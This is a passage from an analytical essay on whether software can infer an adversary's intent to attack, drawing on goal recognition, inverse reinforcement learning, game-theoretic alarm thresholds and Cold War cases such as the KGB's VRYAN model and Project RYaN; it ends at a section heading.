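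Some programs assign a goal a higher probability as behavior makes less sense. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, tested Ramírez and Geffner's formula on an agent in a grid with three possible goals. The agent heads toward the first goal, then repeatedly loops back to the same square. With a low β, the formula gives that goal a probability of 42% when the agent first reaches the square and 48% by the tenth visit, although the loops have brought the agent no closer to any goal. An aircraft circling off the coast could similarly raise the probability that a warning system assigns to one intent. Masters and Sardina's own formula moves the goals' probabilities closer together as behavior becomes inefficient for every goal, until they are about equal. A warning system could use this to report that the aircraft's behavior doesn't fit any intent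 on its list.

They also point out that many of these programs assume the actor behaves as if nobody were watching. That assumption may not hold for pilots near a hostile border, who know about the radar.

### Behavior does not determine goals

The uncertainty about β is one case of a more general problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behavior and tries to recover a reward function, which scores how much the actor wants to take each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions fit the same behavior, even if the actor is perfectly rational. For example, a function that scores every action zero fits any behavior, because no action is better than another. They suggested choosing the function under which the observed behavior is most clearly better than the alternatives.

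Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the actor is rational. They separate the reward function from the "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions and has to infer both. Imagine an observer who knows exactly what a peaceful government would do in every situation. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

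- The government wants peace and pursues it sensibly.
- It wants war, but always does whatever is worst for getting what it wants.
- It wants nothing and acts out of habit.

The last two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't find the sensible one by choosing the simplest, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The explanation about habit needs little more than a description of the behavior. The one about wanting war is barely longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. The sensible explanation has to specify the government's particular biases, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer than the one about habit.

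A warning system could predict an attack without identifying the motive if it had a complete account of what a government would do in every situation. But real observers know only what the government has done so far. A government that has never attacked may be content with peace, or it may want to attack but fear retaliation. Its record would be the same in both cases, but its behavior would differ if retaliation became impossible. In principle, watching a rational actor in enough different situations can settle ambiguities of this kind, but no country will disarm to test this one.

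Extra assumptions can make the problem solvable. Inverse planning produces a definite answer when given a list of goals, a prior for each and a value for β, as in the aircraft example. Researchers have also assumed specific biases, such as short-sightedness, and estimated people's preferences and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what people want and how rational they are "normative", because behavior alone can't confirm them. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. But they also cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Analysts who study a foreign government may therefore misread it even if they all agree.

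Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to computer logs from six attacks to estimate how much each hacker valued such things as doing damage and avoiding detection. Since an attacker's true preferences are usually unavailable, they compared the estimates with what had happened in each attack and with the results of a second inference method. The comparisons mostly agreed, but that doesn't show that the estimates captured what the hackers wanted. One hacker failed to gain greater control of the computer or to erase a downloaded file, and they estimated that this hacker disliked both doing damage and avoiding detection, though the hacker may have wanted to do both and failed. All six attacks were also part of an exercise to evaluate monitoring software for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,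 and the program had no way of discovering that purpose.

### Software that labels aircraft as hostile

A system can avoid the problem by defining intent as something that sensors can measure. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system for fighter pilots that does this. The system first classifies a nearby object as one of eight types, including fighters, bombers, airliners and missiles, and then labels it hostile, suspicious or non-hostile.

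The system receives 13 measurements 50 times a second. Nine describe the object itself, including its speed, altitude, turn rate and radar reflection. The other four describe its distance and angle relative to the pilot's aircraft. Three classifiers each estimate the object's type, and the system merges their estimates using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that doesn't require priors. The theory also lets the system assign belief to "bomber or airliner" as a group without dividing it between the two.

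To decide whether the object is attacking, the system uses three rules taken from fighter tactics. The object must be getting closer and pointing toward the pilot's aircraft, and if it is behind, it must be flying in roughly the same direction. The label then depends on the object's type and on whether it is attacking:

| Type of object | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter, bomber or missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
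| Military helicopter or small drone | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Airliner, civilian helicopter or small civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

(The definitions overlap in the middle row, so an attacking military helicopter meets the conditions for both labels.)

Bhutia and colleagues report an accuracy of 88% for the object's type and 93% for its intent. No suitable recordings were publicly available, so they simulated 500 flights of each type, each lasting 20 seconds, and tested the system on a fifth of them. The simulation is rough in places, with bombers and airliners both flying at 75 to 105 meters per second, less than half the cruising speed of a real airliner. When the researchers scored whole flights, they also counted "bomber or airliner" as a correct answer for either one. This reflects the system's uncertainty, but the crew of the Vincennes needed to know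 whether they were facing a warplane or an airliner.

The classifier's 93% accuracy shows mainly that it can reproduce the researchers' definition of intent from noisy estimates of the object's type. The researchers used the three rules to mark parts of the simulated flights as attacking, then gave the classifier the results of the same rules as inputs. The test couldn't show whether the classifier can tell if a pilot means to attack, because the simulated aircraft had no pilots with intentions.

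In one test flight, a fighter is suspicious at first, becomes hostile when it turns toward the pilot's aircraft, and becomes suspicious again when it turns away. A real enemy pilot might intend to attack the whole time and turn away only to make another pass. If new evidence conflicts strongly with old evidence, the system discards the old evidence and starts again. This helps it keep up with a changing situation but can also erase evidence that the same aircraft was attacking a few seconds earlier.

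The system's inputs include no strategic context, such as the aircraft's nationality or whether there is a war, so it would give an ally on exercise and an enemy on a bombing run the same label if they flew the same way. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't model deception or aircraft that work together.

These labels describe conduct, so "threat" would be a better name for them than "intent". They could still help a pilot with seconds to react, who needs to know that a fighter is on an attacking course, whatever its pilot intends. But a national warning system can't substitute conduct for intent in this way, because the conduct that would establish whether an adversary would attack is the attack itself.

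### When there is no settled intent to find

Even perfect knowledge of an adversary's thinking might not show whether it will attack, because it may not have decided yet. When President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, he and his advisers spent most of a week debating whether to bomb them or blockade the island. A Soviet spy who had heard every word on the second day could at best have told Moscow how likely each option was.

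Intent can also be conditional. A government may not want to attack but be ready to if it believes it is about to be attacked. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it would strike first if it believed this, and no chance otherwise. If there is a 10% chance that it comes to believe this, the probability of an attack is 3%. If the other side then starts its bombers' engines as a precaution and the 10% rises to 40%, the probability of an attack becomes 12%. A warning system that recommended the precaution would have made its own 3% estimate wrong. To avoid this, it would have to predict how the adversary would interpret its side's actions, including any false alarms they might set off in the adversary's own warning system.

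A third difficulty is that "the adversary" is many people. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. It was clear what had happened, but some of Kennedy's advisers mistook it for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. Commanders on the island had made the decision themselves, without an order from Khrushchev. A program that treated the Soviet Union as a single rational actor would have made the same mistake as the advisers. To avoid it, the program would need separate estimates of what the leaders wanted, what the local commanders wanted, and who could act without permission.

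Finally, an adversary who has decided to attack has every reason to hide it.

### Evidence that is expensive to fake

Some evidence carries information about intent. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided what governments say and do into signals and indices. Signals, in his sense, are statements or actions whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a public promise. A dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is inherently connected to what a government can or intends to do, which makes it harder to fake.

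If 95% of peaceful governments would promise not to attack, and 90% of governments planning an attack would too, the likelihood ratio is 90/95, and the promise reduces the odds of an attack by only about 5%. An index is stronger evidence because a government planning an attack would be unlikely to produce it. Two examples were better evidence than anything Moscow or Washington could have said at the time. Khrushchev's trip to New York suggested that no attack was coming, because an attack would have put his life at risk. In Petrov's case, the Soviet warning system reported only five missiles, too few for a serious first strike.

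Sensors are good at detecting evidence of capability. A radar can measure how fast an aircraft flies, and a satellite can photograph submarines leaving port. Such evidence is hard to fake, but it may still fail to show what a government intends. Suppose a government moves its nuclear warheads out of storage. Perhaps 80% of governments planning an attack would do this, compared with 60% of those that feared one and 0.1% of those that felt safe. Seeing the move would then multiply the odds that the government is planning an attack rather than feeling safe by 800, but would multiply the odds that it is planning an attack rather than fearing one by only about 1.3. The move is therefore strong evidence that the government expects a war but very weak evidence that it means to start one.

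An intercepted order to attack would be much better at distinguishing a government that plans to attack from one that is only frightened, because a frightened government would have no reason to issue the order and the sender didn't mean outsiders to read it. Jervis warned, though, that governments can also manipulate this kind of evidence, which he called indices, once they know which indices the other side is watching.

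## What happens when the adversary knows how warnings are judged

Besides faking evidence, a government that knows how its enemy interprets alarms can choose to attack when the enemy will disbelieve them.

A warning system that uses Bayes' rule assigns a low prior to an attack in a calm period because, in the past, governments have mostly attacked after long disputes. But the adversary partly decides how likely such an attack is. An adversary who learns that the system doubts alarms in calm periods has a new reason to attack in one, which could make the historical prior too low.

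Suppose a system catches 95% of attacks in a crisis, when people take alarms seriously, and 60% in calm periods, when they discount them. If 90% of attacks come in crises, the system catches:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If the attacker reverses the split, so that 90% of attacks come in calm periods, the figure drops to 63.5%, even though the sensors and software haven't changed. The designers could have tested the system on every past attack and correctly measured 91.5% for those attacks.

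An attack in a calm period is eight times as likely to achieve surprise as one in a crisis, because the system misses 40% of attacks in calm periods and 5% in crises. An attack in a calm period might still be worth less to the attacker, since governments usually go to war over disputes, and disputes tend to cause crises. But the attacker would prefer to attack in a crisis only if an attack in a calm period were worth less than an eighth as much.

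### A rule that works even if the adversary knows it

Game theorists would look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Finding one here requires more numbers, which are again illustrative. The chance of an attack is 1% a year, and the defender loses 100,000 units if it misses one. The defender could take alarms in calm periods as seriously as those in crises, which would raise detection in calm periods to 95% but add 175 units a year in losses from false alarms. For the attacker, a surprise attack in a calm period is worth half as much as one in a crisis.

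A defender who relies on the record of past attacks expects only a tenth of attacks to come in calm periods. On that estimate, taking calm-period alarms seriously would save 35 units a year but lose 175, so the defender sees a clear case for discounting them. Once the defender does so, the attacker does four times better in calm periods than in crises and moves all attacks there. If the defender responds by taking every alarm seriously, the attacker goes back to attacking in crises. The extra vigilance then looks like a waste, and the defender starts discounting calm-period alarms again.

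The cycle has one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The defender takes six out of seven alarms in calm periods seriously, chosen at random. This makes detection in calm periods 90%, so the attacker gains equally from attacking in either period. Half of all attacks come in calm periods, so the defender loses equally from trusting alarms in those periods and from discounting them. The defender discounts these alarms far less often than the record would suggest, because a tenth of attacks in the record came in calm periods, compared with half at equilibrium.

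The defender can do slightly better by choosing a policy first and letting the attacker see it. If the defender takes seriously just over six in seven of the alarms that come in calm periods, a crisis becomes the better time to attack. The table gives the defender's yearly losses, including those from extra false alarms.

| Policy for calm alarms | Loss if attacks follow the record | Loss once the attacker adapts |
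|---|---|---|
| Discount all of them | 85 | 400 |
| Take just over six in seven seriously | about 205 | about 200 |
| Take all of them seriously | 225 | 225 |

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) uses this kind of game for a similar problem. A defender sets the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm, and an attacker who knows the threshold chooses when to attack. The best threshold is the one that gives the defender the smallest loss when the attacker responds as well as possible.

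These answers depend on what the attacker wants. If a surprise in a calm period were worth as much to the attacker as one in a crisis, the defender couldn't safely discount alarms in calm periods at all. If it were worth an eighth as much, the original 60% would be enough. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) allows for this by giving the defender only a prior over the attacker's possible aims. That makes the calculation more realistic, but it requires another prior that can't be checked against data.

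Taking an alarm seriously can mean having more people look at the data. A country whose forces would survive an attack still needs to be close to 100% sure that the attack is real before it launches.

A successful policy of this kind leaves a misleading record. If vigilance pushes all attacks into crises, nobody will see an attack in a calm period. An official looking for savings could easily conclude that alarms in calm periods are always false and that the vigilance is pointless. A program trained on the record could easily make the same mistake.

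### The same problem in machine learning

Banks and email providers face this problem daily, because borrowers and spammers change their behavior to get past a classifier. Researchers call it strategic classification. According to *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024), a 2016 paper by Hardt and others introduced the standard version, a Stackelberg game in which the designer picks a classifier and people then change their features to get the label they want.

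Suppose a warning system raises an alarm when it counts 50 bombers ready for takeoff. If the adversary can hide 15 in hangars without slowing its attack, a force of 60 will look like 45. A designer who expects this would lower the threshold to 35, but then an ordinary exercise with 40 bombers would set off the alarm.

That calculation requires knowing how many bombers the adversary can hide. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops this assumption. The program receives only the altered features, not the true ones or information about how hard they are to alter, and uses people's responses over many rounds to improve its classifier. A missile warning system might have only one round to learn from, compared with millions for a spam filter.

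The designer also doesn't automatically move first. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) found that a designer who anticipates people's reactions reaches the leader's equilibrium, but one who just keeps reacting to their latest behavior lets them lead. A military that updates its warning rules after each surprise is letting its adversary lead.

A related field, performative prediction, studies predictions that change what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender who charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Most machine learning assumes that a program's predictions don't change the kind of data the world produces. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when a program can cope by retraining on the data that its own predictions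 have produced. If the retraining settles down, it reaches a "performatively stable" point, where the predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them.

They prove that retraining settles under certain conditions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that their framework assumes people's features respond fairly smoothly. An attacker who moves every attack from crises to calm periods as soon as the odds shift doesn't respond smoothly, which is why the defender in the example kept cycling. Each round of retraining would also require new attacks to learn from.

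*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a program can always find a stable point, where its predictions influence events and still come true at the stated rate, but that the results aren't always desirable. Suppose that when the program forecasts a 2% chance of war, everyone stays relaxed and war follows 2% of the time. When it forecasts 40%, the government mobilizes, which frightens the adversary, and war follows 40% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, so a program designed only for accuracy would not favor the 2% forecast.

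### Saving a surprise until it matters

An adversary may also behave predictably for years because it is waiting. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) considers a government that has some means of surprise, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon. Using it risks revealing it, so the government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

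The political scientist Robert Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die game in which each roll sets the stakes. His figures fit the following rules. On each roll, the player can either win that number of dollars, after which the game has an even chance of ending, or pay half that number to wait for the next roll. Playing on every roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher wins $8.25, the highest possible average. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the payments for waiting exceed the winnings.

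The best policy in this kind of model is a threshold: do nothing until the stakes are high enough, then act. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They write *S* for the chance that the resource still works after use and *P* for the chance that it still works if the owner waits. The value of a resource is then:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) ÷ [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w* × (*P* − *S*)]

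Here *s* is what is at stake now, *T* is the threshold, *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the stakes reach *T*, and *w* is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. The owner picks the *T* that maximizes *V*.

Suppose a trick works only once, remains usable until then, and *w* is 0.9. If the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the owner should wait for a 5 or 6, according to the formula. If they are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the owner should wait for 32. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs are more like the second case, because the most important events matter far more than typical ones.

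So a government that is saving a deception for a major war will behave honestly in every minor dispute, as will a government with nothing to hide. Years of honest behavior therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for predicting which kind of government it is when the stakes are highest, even if they help a program accurately predict the next minor dispute. Axelrod concludes that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. He also suggests that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception, presumably because people trust what they can see in detail.

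The argument is weaker for tricks that may soon stop working. If *P* is low, the owner should use the resource almost immediately. Axelrod and Iliev apply this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four unknown software flaws, and somebody might have fixed any of them, so its makers had good reason not to wait. A plan to attack in a calm period, by contrast, could remain usable for decades.

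### Repeated false alerts

An adversary can also teach the other side to ignore a warning. The CIA says its research office hired consultants on deception in the late 1970s, and they drew up ten maxims from past cases. Their examples include surprises that followed repeated false alerts. The research they reviewed suggested that people tend to treat unlikely events as impossible.

A simple statistical rule shows how fast this could work. Suppose an analyst uses the same kind of neutral prior as Barrett and colleagues, treating every rate at which troop build-ups might lead to attacks as equally plausible. After *n* harmless build-ups, the estimated chance that the next one is real is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). That is 8% after ten and under 5% after twenty. The rule assumes that each build-up has the same chance of leading to an attack, regardless of what came before. If the adversary is holding exercises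 to make the twenty-first build-up look routine, the danger rises with each exercise even though the estimate falls.

False alerts can have the same effect even when nobody intends them to. Hitler postponed his attack in the west more than twenty times between November 1939 and May 1940. Hans Oster, a German officer who opposed him, gave several of the dates to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. No attack came on those dates, and by the time Oster sent the right one, Dutch commanders had largely stopped believing the attaché.

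An attacker can exploit a defender's expectation of attack as well as an expectation of peace. In August 1943, eight British Mosquito bombers drew 203 German fighters to Berlin, which the Germans had good reason to think was the target. Meanwhile, the British sent 597 bombers to the rocket station at Peenemünde and lost only 40.

### When "they would not attack now" was wrong

In the spring of 1941, Joseph Stalin had reports from spies, diplomats and foreign governments that Germany was about to invade. He discounted them on the reasonable argument that Hitler would not start a war in the east before finishing the one with Britain. The head of Soviet military intelligence reported in March that Germany would most likely attack after defeating Britain or making peace with it. Stalin also seems to have expected an ultimatum first. Germany encouraged these beliefs by falsely presenting its troops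 in the east as part of its preparations against Britain. It invaded on 22 June with about three million soldiers.

In 1973 Israeli military intelligence relied on the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This assumption, which became known as "the concept", had come partly from good sources close to the Egyptian leadership and had once been accurate. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for those weapons. His army could cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles.

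False alerts made this worse. In the spring of 1973, Israel took expensive precautions against an Egyptian attack that didn't come, and the intelligence chief who had thought war unlikely looked right. Egypt also repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home. In early October the Israelis could see the armies massing on both fronts, and they knew Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria. Military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low on 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

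A program that had stored the concept as a rule would have reached the same conclusion. Giving the rule an expiry date would have helped, as would requiring someone to check periodically whether Sadat still believed it.

Another version of the mistake is to treat missing preparations as evidence of peace. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* describes how American officials decided in the autumn of 1950 that China would not enter the Korean War, because it had not prepared Beijing for air raids, mobilized its economy, or intervened when doing so made the most military sense. In late November, American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", but China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into Korea. The troops marched on mountain roads and hid by day, and officers were allowed to shoot any man who moved while aircraft were overhead.

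This is puzzling, because showing those troops might have deterred the Americans from advancing. In Slantchev's model, a strong country wants its opponent to know its strength while they are bargaining, but to underestimate it if war comes. Suppose the strong country would win 70% of the time against an unprepared opponent and 40% against one that had mobilized further. It may then make the same modest demands as a weak country, accepting a worse deal from bargaining in return for a better chance of winning a war. A country that makes no costly show of force is therefore not necessarily weak or peaceful.

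In early 2022 Russia had well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and American and British officials publicly predicted an invasion. Many others doubted it, including much of the Ukrainian government. The doubters had a precedent, because Russia had massed troops near Ukraine the year before and then pulled many of them back. The French military chief, Thierry Burkhard, said afterward that his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin saw it too.

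The 2022 case is also a reason not to be completely pessimistic, because the Americans and British correctly predicted the invasion. They reportedly had intelligence about Russian plans as well as pictures of Russian troops.

### Why such failures recur

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) argues that American officials had plenty of clues to the Japanese attack of December 1941. But the clues were mixed in with many more irrelevant and contradictory reports, which she calls noise, and became easy to pick out only afterward. Officials also paid more attention to reports that fitted what they expected, such as a Japanese move in Southeast Asia. And they had seen alerts pass without an attack, as in June 1940, when Washington put Hawaii on full alert against a raid from across the Pacific.

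A computer could read far more of those reports than any officer could in 1941, but a report about Japanese interest in ships' berths at Pearl Harbor stands out only to someone who is already considering an attack there.

The political scientist Richard Betts is more pessimistic, arguing in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable because every remedy has drawbacks. Assuming the worst leads to constant alerts, which are expensive, and people soon learn to ignore them. If a permanent devil's advocate has the job of disputing the majority view, the objections become a ritual that nobody takes seriously. Betts thinks reforms can improve warning slightly. His argument applies just as well to the threshold at which a machine issues a warning.

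In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts found no important twentieth-century case of an attack out of the blue. The victims had all been through a long period of tension and knew that war was possible. Petrov's doubts about a sudden attack were therefore consistent with the historical record. Still, a system can't safely discount alarms in calm periods, because attackers have looked for moments when the victim had some reason to disbelieve a warning. Germany's war with Britain provided that reason in 1941, as did Egypt's lack of long-range weapons in 1973. A machine that discounted alarms in calm periods would give attackers another such opportunity, available on any calm day.

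### When each side's estimate includes the other's

The defender in the example only had to worry about an attacker. In a nuclear standoff, both sides have warning systems, and each may fear that the other will attack by mistake. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war that neither wants.

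*The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980), describes an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and each belief is a further reason to shoot first.

Schelling first shows that this spiral needn't happen between rational players who know the basic risks. Suppose each player values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being the victim of a surprise attack at −0.5. Each player does best to hold back as long as the chance that the other will attack irrationally or by accident is below 50%. If both chances are below 50% and both players know it, neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear, so the danger doesn't grow. If either chance is above 50%, both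 players attack at once.

The spiral returns when the warning system is imperfect. A player that becomes more worried will lower its threshold for treating a signal as an attack, which reduces the risk of missing a real attack but raises the risk of retaliating against a false alarm. The other player is then more likely to be attacked by mistake, so it has reason to lower its own threshold too.

As a rough illustration, suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of attacking by mistake, and adds to that 1% half the chance it sees of the other attacking. The first adjustment brings both to 1.5%, the next to 1.75%, and they eventually level off at 2%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they level off at 10%. If each adds all of it, they never level off.

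Both players would be better off if they lowered the sensitivity of their systems together. Schelling finds that if both are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, they would prefer to have none. But neither can check that the other has kept such an agreement, because each could inspect the other's radars but not how long its commanders would wait to be sure. Schelling suggests changing things both can see, for instance by building forces that are visibly bad at surprise attack. The richer side might even pay to improve the other's warning system.

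This is a problem for a machine that treats its prior as a fact about the adversary. Part of that prior is the chance that the adversary's own system will make a mistake, which depends on how dangerous the machine's side looks. The problem also complicates the earlier advice to take alarms in calm periods seriously, which holds only if the response doesn't look like preparation for an attack. Rechecking the data or moving leaders to a safer place is fairly unlikely to look that way, but starting the bombers' engines is more likely to.

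### Can the defender avoid being exploited?

Stalin and the Israeli analysts judged warnings without computers, and their enemies still exploited their assumptions. So it would be unfair to reject machines just because an adversary can learn how they assess warnings. A machine's assumptions are also easier for its owners to find and change. Israeli intelligence kept its concept for about a year after Sadat had abandoned it, partly because senior officers had staked their reputations on it.

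A machine has a weakness that an officer doesn't, though, because a spy can steal a copy of it. The adversary could then test thousands of simulated build-ups on the copy until it found one that the program classified as harmless, and could be fairly confident that the real system would respond the same way. Nobody could have tested Petrov this way, and an attacker in 1983 wouldn't have known who was on duty.

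Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection, because an adversary can learn a good deal about it by sending aircraft or submarines toward the border and seeing what sets off an alert. Secrecy also prevents the rule from deterring anyone. In the worked example, the attacker avoids calm periods only because it knows that the defender will take most alarms in those periods seriously. A defender should therefore want the enemy to know that it is vigilant, but to hide any circumstances in which it still discounts alarms.

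Randomness helps even if the adversary has a copy of the program. According to research on spam filtering and intrusion detection cited in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks as a Multi-Stage Security Game* (2018), randomizing the detection threshold may force an attacker to design less efficient attacks. A missile warning system could reasonably use chance to decide which alarms raised in calm periods get a full investigation, but using chance to help decide whether to launch would be much harder to defend.

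The best reply is that an adversary would risk too much by faking some conditions, which was Jervis's point about indices. If the Soviets had learned that the Americans discounted alarms while the Soviet leader was in the United States, they could have exploited this only by putting him in danger, so the discount would have been fairly safe even if the Americans had published it.

The burden has to be large compared with what the attacker hopes to gain. Calling up reservists and sending them home is a large expense for an army on exercise, but a small one for an army preparing to cross the Suez Canal. The attacker also has to see it as a burden, which the French services wrongly took for granted in 2022. And the reply works only when others can see the burdensome steps a government has taken, whereas China hid its army in 1950.

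A designer could use this to decide how far each piece of context should lower the probability of an attack. A leader's visit could lower it a lot, and a promise very little. A period of calm should lower it less than the historical record suggests, because an attacker can create one just by waiting.

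## How earlier computer models of strategic context performed

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer program to work out when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt the United States into a nuclear attack. This program is the closest historical test of whether a machine can judge an adversary's situation and aims, and its results were poor. The CIA tried a more modest approach in the same period, using Bayes' rule. Political scientists have since built statistical models that forecast wars.

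### The VRYAN model

Most public information about the Soviet program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret study that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The program's name, VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB developed the program in the mid-1970s and reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a computer model.

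Soviet analysts called this balance the "correlation of forces", which covered economic and political strength as well as weapons. VRYAN calculated it from 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program gave the combined power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

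| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The program's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical; anything lower was dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. Some KGB officials had hoped that technological progress would gradually close the gap, but the score fell instead. At a score below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage adds that the Soviet Union would then have launched a preemptive attack within a few weeks, but the released text doesn't show who made this claim. The board found no apparent link between the program and any military plans.

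### Does superiority invite attack?

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive overall superiority. The whole program depended on this assumption, because a score of 45 measures only Soviet strength and not what American leaders want.

There was already good evidence against the assumption. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and had far more of them than the Soviet Union for over a decade afterward, but it didn't attack. The United States also didn't attack after the Soviet collapse in 1991, when Russia's economy and armed forces shrank drastically.

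A country 45% as powerful as its rival is also not necessarily safe to attack. Later American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to meet their wartime objectives. That shortfall would have alarmed a Soviet planner, but the remaining 1,500 or so nuclear warheads still gave any American president a strong reason not to attack.

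The program's 40,000 elements reportedly came from the factors Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. Labor reserves and industrial output matter a great deal in a war that lasts years, but much less when missiles arrive in half an hour.

Even with better inputs, the score would not have given the probability of an attack. Combining it with a satellite alarm using Bayes' rule would have required knowing how much more likely an attack was at a score of 45 than at 60. There had never been a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so there was no data to estimate this from, and the thresholds were guesses.

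### Project RYaN

The Soviet computer model VRYAN tracked slow changes in national power, so it couldn't show that an attack was only days away. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) reports that the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate of world trends. Fischer calls the estimate "more of a long-range forecast than a storm warning", but says the Politburo reacted as if a hurricane were on its way. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began Project RYaN, a joint effort to look for signs of one.

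Soviet leaders calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to install in West Germany would leave Moscow about eight minutes of warning, so they had reason to want earlier notice. (The missiles could not actually reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources credited them with a longer range.) In a February 1983 directive, the KGB estimated that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the strike. Officers who noticed the preparations could therefore give Moscow about a week's warning.

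The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists what they were supposed to look for. An indicator is an observable event taken as evidence that somebody is preparing an attack. The list includes:

- a large number of official cars parked at the White House
- a mass campaign for blood donations
- the mass slaughter of livestock, with long-term storage of the meat
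- the closing of the largest museums, perhaps under the pretext of repairs

Other entries are more sensible, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage and the hurried departure of missile submarines. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of essays by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer on the East German files, Nate Jones says the full catalogue makes the project look more rational than earlier accounts did. By 1986 the catalogue contained 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree.

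Fischer, writing in the same collection, finds no sign that anyone ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights, and the files don't show how many would have meant an attack. He thinks some of the indicators came from Hitler's invasion of 1941, and that others reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war. An army that expects a long war might slaughter its cattle in advance. But about a third of American strategic forces were permanently on alert, so the United States could have attacked without doing that first.

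Adding up indicators is also risky when several share a cause. The catalogue has separate entries for extraordinary meetings of the National Security Council, frequent visits to the White House by leading politicians, a crowded parking lot, late work in government offices, and sudden cancellations of travel. A single long meeting about a hostage crisis could produce all five. Suppose each is three times as likely before an attack as at other times. An analyst who treats them as independent would multiply the odds of an attack by 243 (3⁵), when the meeting might justify multiplying them by only 3.

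### Reports that officers did not believe

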